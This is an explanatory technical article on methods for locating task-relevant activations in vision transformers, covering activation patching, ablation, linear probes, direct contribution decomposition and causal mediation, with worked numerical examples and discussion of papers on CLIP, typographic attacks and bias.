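# Methods for locating task-relevant activations in vision transformers

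## What are the activations of a vision transformer, and when does one matter for a task?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, and many image classifiers and models that combine images with text now use it. While processing an image, the network computes tens of thousands of intermediate vectors, called activations. Only some of them may matter for a given task, such as recognising a zebra. Researchers try to identify those to explain how the model works and to correct its mistakes without retraining it.

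### One image, from pixels to answer

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the original design, with patches 16 pixels on a side. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel colour image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned matrix turns them into a patch embedding, a vector that also happens to have 768 entries. The model then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image. Finally, the model adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, since nothing else in the sequence marks where in the image each patch came from.

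Twelve layers follow, each with twelve attention heads and a feed-forward block. Each head computes three 64-entry vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden neurons and processes each token separately, so only attention can move information between tokens, such as information about a stripe in one corner of the picture to the class token.

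Heads and feed-forward blocks do not overwrite a token's vector. They add to it. The running sum at each token is the residual stream, and for the class token it comes to this (leaving out constant bias terms):

final class token = initial class token + 144 head outputs + 12 feed-forward outputs

The model normalises that sum, and a last linear layer converts it into one raw score, or logit, per class. Each head adds its own term to the sum, so its contribution can be identified and removed. The parts still interact, because every later head and block computes its output from the sum so far.

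The model has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. Treating each head's output at each token as a separate activation gives 144 × 197 = 28,368 candidates, and the feed-forward blocks contain 36,864 hidden neurons in total. Testing candidates one at a time is slow but possible, but there are too many combinations to test them all, so every practical method avoids that search. The 144 heads alone have 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 7 × 10^26 years. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a larger model with 32 blocks of 16 heads, which has 2^512 subsets of heads, and testing each subset would have required a trial on held-out images.

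### What has counted as a task

"Task" is a loose word in this literature, and a finding about one kind of task need not carry over to another.

The narrowest kind of task is distinguishing one class from the others. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) picked a target class and looked for the connections that keep images of that class correctly classified. They used an ordinary ViT-B classifier and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so its logit for "zebra" is the dot product of the image's vector and the vector of a text naming the class.

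Hojel and colleagues instead studied tasks that the user demonstrates with an example. The model they used, MAE-VQGAN, receives a two-by-two grid containing an example input, the matching output, a new query image and a blank quarter to fill in. Depending on the example, the same network segments the foreground, adds colour, brightens a dark photo or fills in a missing part of an image. Here the task information is whatever distinguishes segmenting from colourising, regardless of what the picture shows.

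A third line of work concerns models' ability to read text in images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows CLIP labeling a photo of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is superimposed on it. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and they usually want to locate the reading ability so that they can suppress it.

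Another task is answering questions about an image, which requires a language component. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an early experiment on BLIP, a question-answering model, that adds noise to all 577 image embeddings and then restores internal states one by one to see which bring back the right answer. *V-SEAM* (2025) replaces the noise with edits to objects, attributes or relations in the picture. The states restored in BLIP were in the question encoder, not in the vision transformer, so this kind of evidence bears on the vision transformer only indirectly.

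### Patching and ablation

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 until it could count one to ten black shapes on an empty grid without error. One of their images shows a square and a rectangle, and the model answers 2. A second image is the same but without the rectangle, and the model answers 1.

Processing the image with both shapes is the clean run, and processing the image without the rectangle is the corrupted run. Patching combines them:

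1. Run the model on both images and save the activations.
2. Run it again on the corrupted image, but at one chosen layer and position replace the activation with the one saved from the clean run.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the logit for "2" with the logit for "1".

If this logit difference moves towards "2", the transplanted activation carried something that the later layers use. Huang and Chang found that transplanting the rectangle's activation flips the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Transplanting an empty patch's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run flips the answer from 2 to 1, also only in early layers. A component's indirect effect is the change in output that passes through it when its activation is replaced. Researchers often restate this effect as a recovered fraction, which is the share of the gap between the two runs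 that the transplant closes.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying an activation from the clean run to the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the model needs two heads together, restoring one alone does not recover the answer, but damaging either one breaks it. If either head can do the job, restoring one is enough, and damaging one does no harm. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of the mechanism.

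Ablation needs no second image. The experimenter sets a component's contribution to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and checks what the model can no longer do. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) applies this to attention heads in CLIP, zeroing what each selected head adds to the class token and leaving its effect on the patch tokens unchanged. Ablation is cruder than patching because it removes everything the activation carried, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two images. Heimersheim and Nanda add that zero has no special meaning as an activation value, and that ablation tends to push a model further from its normal states than patching does.

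These operations became popular in research on language models and are harder to apply to images. In text, researchers looking for task information could restrict their search to the last token of the prompt. Hojel and colleagues point out that images have no such obvious place to look, and MAE-VQGAN does not process its tokens in order. A classifier does have a class token, but that only marks where the answer comes out. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) contrasts the handful of tokens in typical language studies with the hundreds in a ViT, many of which encode similar features. Changing one token may therefore have little effect, because its neighbours still hold the same information. Images also have no natural equivalent of a word to swap. Replacing a name turns "The Colosseum is in" into "The Louvre is in", but a zebra covers many patches, and Żukowska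 and colleagues had to use images in which software had cut out the object and painted in a plausible background. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) comes closer to a word swap by pairing a picture of a puppy with one of a goat, though two such photographs may differ in much besides the animal.

### Containing, using and sufficing

Papers often say that an activation "encodes" or "is responsible for" a task. That can mean any of three things.

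An activation *contains* task information if someone can recover the information from it. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives the activation and nothing else. The model *uses* the activation if changing it changes the model's output. And a set of components *suffices* if the model still performs the task when only those components work normally. Żukowska and colleagues make this last idea precise for a circuit, a set of connections between components. They feed every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run, then require that

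performance of the full model − performance with the circuit alone ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. The field calls this property faithfulness.

An activation can contain information that the model does not use. In the counting model, a linear probe reads the number of shapes from the class token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. But when Huang and Chang transplanted the class token at that depth, the model's answer did not change. It changed only when they transplanted the token in the final layers. They tentatively suggest that attention is still adding new signals to the class token in the middle layers, so a transplant there does not determine the answer. In the final layers, the count can also be read with over 90% accuracy from the tokens covering the shapes, but patching those tokens has no effect. This is partly because the classifier reads only the class token, so whatever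 a patch token contains after the last attention step cannot affect the output.

An activation can also affect the answer when probes recover little about the count from it, as is the case for tokens like the square's in the middle layers. The square appears in both images, but when Huang and Chang copied its activation from a middle layer of the two-shape run to the same place in the one-shape run, the answer changed from 1 to 2. I would not put too much weight on the weak probe results, because a probe has to pick the right count out of ten, while a transplant only has to shift the answer from 1 to 2.

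Huang and Chang tested one trained model on twenty pairs of artificial images, so their result shows that activations can contain information the model doesn't use, but not how often this happens. For larger models, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) similarly distinguishes probing, which establishes only that information is decodable, from patching, which locates processing that influences the output. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, report a related failure in models that join a vision transformer to a language model. The visual representations can be powerful, but the language model uses them poorly.

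A model can use an activation for a task even if that activation isn't enough to produce the correct answer by itself. Huang and Chang also took an image with a rectangle and two squares and removed both squares, which lowered the model's answer from 3 to 1. Transplanting the rectangle's activation from the clean run raised the answer to 2 in two of the later layers, but never restored it to 3.

Even if patching in a clean activation fully restores the answer in a corrupted run, this does not show that the activation is enough to perform the task alone. An activation from a late layer depends on all the clean computation before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head copies "Nobel" to the next position and a later neuron combines the two words. Patching in the neuron's clean output restores the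 answer, but the neuron could not have produced that output without the head.

CLIP's activations contain information about text in an image, and the model uses that information when it classifies the image. Hufe and colleagues used a probe to read the superimposed word from the class token with over 99% accuracy at the final layer of every model they tested. When they ablated selected heads, accuracy on a typographic version of ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on the ordinary version fell by less than 1%. The ablation, unlike the probe, justifies calling those heads a cause of the mistakes.

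### Why a heat map is not an answer

Many tools for explaining vision transformers produce a heat map over the image. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature attribution, because it scores parts of the input, and distinguishes it from component attribution, which scores parts of the network. People confuse the two because they share most of their techniques, including perturbations and gradients.

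Attention rollout is a well-known example, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) devised for text in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average the attention weights of all heads in a layer, mix the result equally with an identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiply these matrices across layers. In a ViT, the class token's row of the product gives one number per patch. Averaging the heads discards information about what each head did, which a component score needs. Rollout also ignores the task. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observe that it returns the same map for an image regardless of the target class.

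Chefer and colleagues fixed that problem by weighting each head's attention with gradients and relevance scores for a chosen class before combining the layers, so their maps change with the class. Their method computes scores inside individual heads but then averages over the heads, so the result is again a number for each patch.

A good heat map for the cat labelled "Goose" would highlight the letters, but it wouldn't show which attention heads carried that information to the class token, so an engineer wouldn't know what to switch off inside the network. Liu and colleagues scored the heads, then shifted attention in the selected heads from the image patches to the class token. This improved accuracy by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four sets of typographic attacks, without removing the letters from the images.

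## What can be learned from activations without intervening?

Scoring components takes the least compute when researchers run the model normally on a set of images, save the activations and do arithmetic on them. One pass per image gives scores for every head, token and layer, whereas patching requires a new run for each component tested. Researchers mostly use three kinds of score: how an activation varies between tasks, how well a small classifier can extract information from it, and how much it adds to the final answer.

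### Variation between tasks

Hojel and colleagues reasoned that an activation carrying the task should change when the task changes and stay much the same when only the picture changes. They ran MAE-VQGAN on 100 prompts from Pascal-5i, a set of photographs with segmentation masks, and recorded each head's output at each token for each task. Their formula is

score = variance over all tasks ÷ mean variance within one task

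where each variance is a sum over all entries of the vector. Suppose two heads each output a single number, and each processes three segmentation prompts and three colourisation prompts:

| | Segmentation | Colourisation | Variance over all six | Mean variance within a task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1, 4, 7 | 8, 11, 14 | 18.25 | 6 | 3.04 |
| Head B | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 6, 10 | 10.92 | 10.67 | 1.02 |

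Anyone who sees head A's output can name the task. Head B's output depends almost entirely on the picture.

If every task has the same number of prompts, this formula cannot give a score below 1, because the variance over all tasks equals the mean variance within a task plus the variance of the task averages. But Hojel and colleagues report scores as low as 0.02. They probably used only the variance of the task averages as the numerator, which would fit their description of the score as a ratio of inter-task to intra-task variance. This lowers every score by exactly 1 (to 2.04 and 0.02 for heads A and B), so the ranking of the heads stays the same.

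To check the score, they measured how well a head's activations cluster by task, using the silhouette, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette approaches 1 for tight, separate groups and falls below zero when points tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. The top head, head 3 in layer 26, scored 2.17 and had a silhouette of 0.36. Two randomly chosen heads scored 0.23 and 0.13, with silhouettes of 0.07 and 0.04. The two lowest heads scored about 0.02, with silhouettes of −0.05 and −0.03. In a plot of another low-ranked head, the activations formed many small clusters that mixed the tasks, probably because they depended on the content of the pictures.

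The check covers only six heads and adds little independent evidence. Like the original measure, the silhouette score compares the spread within groups with the distance between them, and it uses the same activations, so the two measures were very unlikely to disagree. Together they show that some heads' outputs differ by task, but they don't explain why the outputs differ.

Hojel and colleagues note that a head could score highly just because it responds to colour. A segmentation prompt contains a black-and-white mask, while other prompts contain full-colour photographs. A head that responded only to the amount of colour in the grid would have steady outputs within each task and different outputs across tasks, even if the model never used those outputs to identify the task. They used the score mainly for intuition and to narrow a search. When they patched the top-scoring positions directly,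 the model segmented no better than when they patched random ones.

### Linear probes

Given an activation *h* from one place in the frozen model, a linear probe predicts

the class *c* with the largest value of *w*<sub>c</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>c</sub>

where the weights *w* and *b* come from training on labelled images. Its score is its accuracy on new images. Repeating this at every layer shows where a label becomes easy to read.

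Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 image datasets. They probed eight places inside every layer, while most earlier studies probed only the end of each layer. The usual choice, the residual stream after the last layer, was rarely the best. In 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the most accurate probe read the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block. For a 307-million-parameter version of the original ViT, probes at the best place were on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate than probes at the usual one.

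The hidden layer of a feed-forward block is wider than the residual stream (four times as wide in ViT-B/16). This gives a linear classifier more inputs, which alone could raise its accuracy, so higher accuracy there is not enough to conclude that feed-forward blocks hold the task information. The best place to probe also depends on the images. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse.

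High probe accuracy shows that a simple readout exists, which can be true even of a network that has learned nothing. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used probes to estimate depth in images. Even in a ViT with random weights, the probe's mean error was only about 0.107, because the position embeddings already contain some information about depth. Pretraining reduced that error by 23%. Without the random-weight baseline, readers could easily credit training with everything the probe could read.

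The same study then removed the direction that the probe relied on, one of 768, and the depth error rose by 165%. Removing any other direction raised it by less than 1%. This ties the depth information to one direction, but the experiment measured only how well depth could be estimated, not whether the model needs depth for its own task.

In Huang and Chang's counting model, ranking components by probe accuracy would have placed empty background tokens in the final layers above the middle-layer tokens that affect the answer. Probes could decode the count from those background tokens, even though activation patching there has little effect.

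### Direct contributions to the answer

A probe learns its own readout, but the model already has one in its last linear layer. Because the final class token is a sum, each head's share of a logit difference is

(*w*<sub>right</sub> − *w*<sub>rival</sub>) · head output

where the two *w* vectors are the last layer's weights for the right class and its rival. If one head's share is +2.0, another's is −0.5 and everything else adds +0.3, the logit difference is 1.8, and the first head did most to produce the right answer. In CLIP, the vector that represents a caption takes the place of *w*.

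An attention block's output can be split exactly into a sum with one term per head. The standard code concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one matrix, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) explains why this is equivalent. Normalisation is harder to split, because it divides the whole sum by a standard deviation that depends on every term. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, record the mean and standard deviation during the run and treat them as constants. The terms then add up exactly, but only for that run, since removing a head would change the standard deviation.

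Gandelsman and colleagues first tested which terms in the final sum affect CLIP's classification accuracy. They replaced terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. Replacing the terms from every feed-forward block at once lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing those from all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but replacing those from the last four reduced accuracy drastically. They call this mean-ablation, but it changes only the final sum and not the inputs to later layers, so the result can be computed from saved activations.

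### Describing heads in words

CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so a sentence can describe a head's contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that finds such sentences:

1. Collect one head's contributions over many images.
2. From 3,498 candidate sentences, generated with ChatGPT, choose the one along whose direction the contributions vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences, then choose again.

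For one head in layer 22 of ViT-L/14, the algorithm selected the descriptions "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". For other heads, it selected descriptions of colours, numbers of objects or letters of the alphabet. The letters head is plausible given that *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced CLIP's vulnerability to written words to particular heads.

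The sentences capture most of what the late heads add. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 sentences could express, and averaged out the rest, accuracy was still 72.77%. But not every head's sentences share a theme as clearly as the shape head's do. The sentences for one head in layer 21 describe dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the right sentence may be missing from the list, or that some heads can be understood only together.

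They tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where models often classify by the background instead of the bird. When they replaced the outputs of heads whose sentences concerned places with their averages, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. The labels clearly helped, but the best of five random sets of ten heads reached 57.7%, about 40% of the same gain.

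Most vision transformers have no matching text encoder. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, got around this by learning a linear map from each component's contribution into CLIP's space. They kept the maps close to rotations so that a component's dominant feature would stay dominant. To score a component for a feature such as "pattern", they take the directions for "spotted", "striped", "checkered" and so on, and compute

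score = correlation between the component's contribution and the whole representation, both projected onto those directions

A correlation does not measure the size of a component's contribution, so a component that adds very little can score as high as one that adds a lot, provided its contribution rises and falls with the total.

In these models, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several components often encoded the same feature and that some components encoded several features. They also averaged out layers one after another, starting from the last. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained on ImageNet, soon fell to zero, but the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained models did so only after more than half their layers had been averaged out. The ranking of components was still useful, since averaging out the ten most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on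 Waterbirds in all six models they tried. In DeiT, it rose from 0.73 to 0.82.

Specialisation also depends on training. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports that ordinary DINOv2 heads respond to different content within an image, and that extra training objectives make them also specialise by image region. A head's role in one encoder is therefore weak evidence of what the head in the same position does in another encoder.

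### What the final sum leaves out

Suppose an early head detects stripes and writes this information to the patch tokens that cover a zebra, and a late head copies it to the class token. The information is credited entirely to the late head, because the early head's output on those patches is not a term in the class token's sum. That output therefore has a direct contribution of zero, even though the late head would have had nothing to copy without it.

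CLIP's last four attention layers make nearly all of the direct contribution to its output, but earlier layers may be just as necessary because they can affect the output through later ones. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure these indirect effects. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their algorithm could in principle compute how one component acts through another, but they leave that to future work.

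An attention head can contribute a lot directly to the output and still be dispensable. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ablated the six heads with the largest projections onto the output in a text classifier that detects malicious prompts. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by at most 0.015. They suspect that other parts of the network compensate.

The head may also matter for every task, not just the one in question. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding heads in a language model that produce country names. When heads were chosen by their average direct score for country words, flipping the sign of their outputs damaged answers about countries and other answers equally. The effect was more targeted when heads were chosen by how much of the variation in their outputs could be explained by country words.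 The argument isn't specific to text, but no one has yet made this comparison for the vision encoders discussed here.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to classify people by profession. CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. To locate this bias, they compared each attention head's average contribution for a profession with the text for that profession and with demographic texts such as "Woman" or "Older person". They then averaged out the heads that aligned with a demographic text.

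Ablating the four heads selected for gender reduced Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.381 to 0.362, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381. Most of the improvement for doctors came from one head in the last layer. Ablating it alone raised accuracy on female doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%. For age, the same procedure selected three heads, but ablating them changed almost nothing overall (0.224 to 0.222) and slightly increased the bias for guards, the profession with the largest age bias. Yasser and colleagues could not have predicted from the scores that ablating the age heads would be ineffective.

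The gender result may also be somewhat inflated, because Yasser and colleagues chose their selection thresholds from 2,400 combinations to minimise the same bias measure they report. The random heads had no such advantage.

### Activations that are merely large

Ranking components by the size of their activations can be misleading because a highly active unit may be lowering the score of the class in question, as Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They removed channels from ResNet-50, an image classifier that is not a transformer, and found that choosing channels by their contribution to the output destroyed recognition of a target class with fewer removals than choosing them by activation.

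Another complication in vision transformers is that a few tokens can have vectors far longer than all the others. Darcet and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models reuse tokens from redundant parts of an image as working space, and that these tokens hold little information about their own patch and much about the image as a whole. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which re-tests their claims, defines these tokens as the top 2% by vector length. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to specific neurons and cites evidence that some massive activations work as constant biases. Ranking activations by raw size is likely to pick out these outliers first, whatever the task.

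The scores in this section can also be distorted, but the fixes are simple. The variance ratio sums over all entries of a vector, so one entry with very high variance can outweigh hundreds of informative ones unless the experimenter rescales each entry first. Odonnat and colleagues rescale the inputs to their probes. A constant bias can make a large direct contribution for every image, and subtracting each component's average removes it.

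Those remedies correct the scores but don't show what the large tokens do, and removing the tokens may not show it either. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that when the largest tokens in a vision transformer are missing, other ordinary-looking tokens grow to extreme size and take over the missing tokens' role in attention.

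## How does causal mediation score a component?

Decomposing the class token's final sum gives no score to an early head that detects stripes, even if the model cannot recognise a zebra without it. Causal mediation can give the head a score because the experimenter changes its activation and recomputes every later layer. This score, called the indirect effect, comes from causal inference.

### Two paths from a cause to an outcome

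Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. So two paths lead from the drug to recovery:

- drug → recovery
- drug → headache → aspirin → recovery

Suppose 40 out of 100 patients recover without treatment. The drug itself cures another 20, and the aspirin that patients take because of it cures another 10, so 70 recover with treatment. Pearl defines three effects:

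- The **total effect** compares treatment with no treatment: 70 − 40 = 30.
- The **natural direct effect** comes from giving everyone the drug but holding each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without it: 60 − 40 = 20.
- The **natural indirect effect** comes from withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it: 50 − 40 = 10.

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that this is true of linear systems but not in general. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because measuring it means holding aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

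These effects are easier to measure in a neural network than in medicine, because researchers can rerun a network on the same input with whatever activations they choose, but they can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. In a vision transformer, a change to the image corresponds to the drug, one component to the aspirin, and the model's answer to recovery.

A head's indirect effect includes everything that passes through the head, whether the head writes directly to the class token or a later head copies its output there. The direct contribution calculated from the final sum is therefore only part of the indirect effect. Pearl's direct effect, unlike this direct contribution, is whatever reaches the answer without passing through the head.

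### From medicine to language models

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to transformers in a study of gender bias in the language model GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 2.4% and 31.5%. The replacement is the treatment, and the outcome is the ratio of the two probabilities.

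The test for attention heads used longer sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people. It kept the original sentence but gave a head the attention weights it would have had with the other pronoun. In GPT-2 small, changing ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a larger GPT-2 recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

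They also checked which route the effect took by restoring a state as before while freezing the feed-forward blocks at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, whereas freezing attention caused no similar loss. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a general method for testing whether an effect runs along particular paths between components. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these paths because a changed activation reaches everything downstream.

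In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied tasks rather than facts. Their prompts gave examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and ended with a new word for the model to answer. To remove the task information, they shuffled the answers among the examples. They then replaced one head's activation with its average over many unshuffled prompts. The average keeps what those prompts have in common and blurs their particular words, so researchers can insert it into any prompt without finding a matching one.

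Todd and colleagues added together the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. They call the sum, a kind of task vector, a function vector. Without any examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly across six tasks. Adding the function vector in a middle layer raised this to 57.5%, while adding the average of the whole residual stream raised it to only 9.5%. These percentages cover only questions the model could answer with ten examples. This test is stronger than checking whether the activations form clusters, because the vector had to make the model perform the task on new prompts. Researchers still use the procedure on language models, as in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026).

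### The procedure

Researchers differ in their choice of inputs and outcome measures, but they all repeat the patching experiment for every component:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs, and record every component's clean activation and the corrupted run's outcome.
2. Run the corrupted input again with one component's clean activation in place, and record how much the outcome changes.
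3. Undo the replacement and repeat step 2 for the next component.
4. Repeat everything for other inputs and average the scores.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that replacing one component's activation with its activation on another input measures exactly Pearl's natural indirect effect. Inserting an average activation instead departs slightly from Pearl's definition, because the average may not equal the component's activation on any real input.

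A researcher must also decide what counts as one component. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, so 50 image pairs require 7,200 patched runs if each head is patched at all its tokens at once. Scoring each head separately at each of 197 tokens requires about 1.4 million runs. Patching all tokens at once also detects effects that are spread over many image patches, but it cannot show which of those patches mattered.

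### Average indirect effect

Todd and colleagues score a head by how much its average activation for a task raises the probability of the right answer on uninformative prompts:

average indirect effect = mean of (probability with the head patched − probability without patching)

Suppose a model that reads both images and text must name the object above another object, but the examples in its prompt don't reveal that "above" is the relation in question. Researchers patch two heads, one at a time, on three such prompts:

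| | Unpatched | Head A patched | Head B patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Average change | | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Head A's average indirect effect is 0.09, so patching in its average activation makes the right answer nine percentage points more likely on average. Head B scores zero even though patching it changes the probability on every prompt, because the increases and decreases cancel out.

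Todd and colleagues average over all their tasks as well as over prompts. If head A scored 0.09 for "above" and 0.01 for "below", its overall score would be 0.05, and it would rank behind a head that scored 0.06 for both. Averaging over tasks helps find heads that contribute to many tasks, but it can hide a head that matters for only one. A researcher who wants the heads for one task should average over that task's prompts only.

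The score also depends on how uninformative the prompts are. If the model can guess the answer without patching, patching can't improve its performance much. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of questions correctly when Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in its examples.

### Recovered fraction

An increase of 0.09 means little without knowing how much there was to regain. The recovered fraction divides the indirect effect by the total effect:

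recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Say a classifier's logit difference between "zebra" and "horse" is +4 on a photograph of a zebra and −2 on a version without the stripes. The gap is 6. Four heads, patched one at a time, might give these results:

| Head | Logit difference after patching | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| C | +1 | (1 + 2) ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| D | −2 | (−2 + 2) ÷ 6 = 0 |
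| E | −3.5 | (−3.5 + 2) ÷ 6 = −0.25 |
| F | +5.5 | (5.5 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.25 |

Restoring head C closes half the gap, and restoring head D has no effect. By the averages Meng and colleagues report, restoring the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered about 47% (8.7 ÷ 18.6) of what the noise had removed.

A negative value means that the clean activation moved the model's answer further from the clean answer. Some heads do normally work against the task, but a value may also be negative because an activation from one image conflicts with the rest of what the model has computed from the other. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found many negative values in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* and suggested this conflict as one explanation. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off heads with negative values in similar models.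 Performance gradually declined, by amounts that differed between models, and did not consistently improve, so a negative value is not a good reason to remove a head.

A value above one means that the patched run favoured the right answer more strongly than the clean run did. This can happen if the clean image activates one head that supports "zebra" and another that opposes it, but only the supporting head is patched in. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that opposing heads make it hard to judge a circuit, because half of the supporting heads may appear to recover the full performance if the opposing heads are left out. They call this an unsolved problem.

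Recovered fractions for different heads need not add up to one, so a fraction of 0.5 does not mean that a head does half the task. Two heads each score 1 if either can restore the answer alone, and they may each score 0 if both are necessary.

The recovered fraction can also be misleading when its denominator is very small or very large. If removing the stripes lowers the logit difference by only 0.1, a random change of 0.3 produces a recovered fraction of 3. Researchers can avoid this by using only pairs of images that produce clearly different answers. A very large denominator makes almost any explanation appear to recover nearly 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a corrupted input that makes a model confidently wrong, so that its loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, is very large. They suggest comparing with the loss of a model that gives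 every answer the same probability.

### Restoring and damaging

The procedure above tests whether a clean activation can restore the answer. The reverse experiment replaces one activation in a clean run with its corrupted version, which tests whether the answer depends on the clean activation. The two experiments can rank components in opposite orders.

Imagine two heads that both detect stripes, in a model that needs only one of them to recognise a zebra. In another model, one head detects stripes, another detects a horse's shape, and the model needs both. The logit difference is again +4 on the clean image and −2 on a corrupted image that removes what both heads detect:

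| | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Damage one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | −2 → +4, all of the gap regained | +4 → +4, nothing lost |
| Jointly required pair | −2 → −2, nothing regained | +4 → −2, all of the gap lost |

An experimenter who only restored heads would conclude that neither head in the second model mattered.

A jointly required pair of components is like a patient who needs both the drug and aspirin. Giving that patient aspirin without the drug does nothing, but taking the aspirin away during treatment undoes the cure. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which for this patient is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, the indirect effects of a change and its reverse have the same size and opposite signs, so one experiment would be enough, but transformers are nonlinear, so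 both experiments are necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models with backup heads, which become more active when another head fails. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Damaging the original head would reveal only the remaining 30% or so, so the head would look less important than it is but would still show up in the results.

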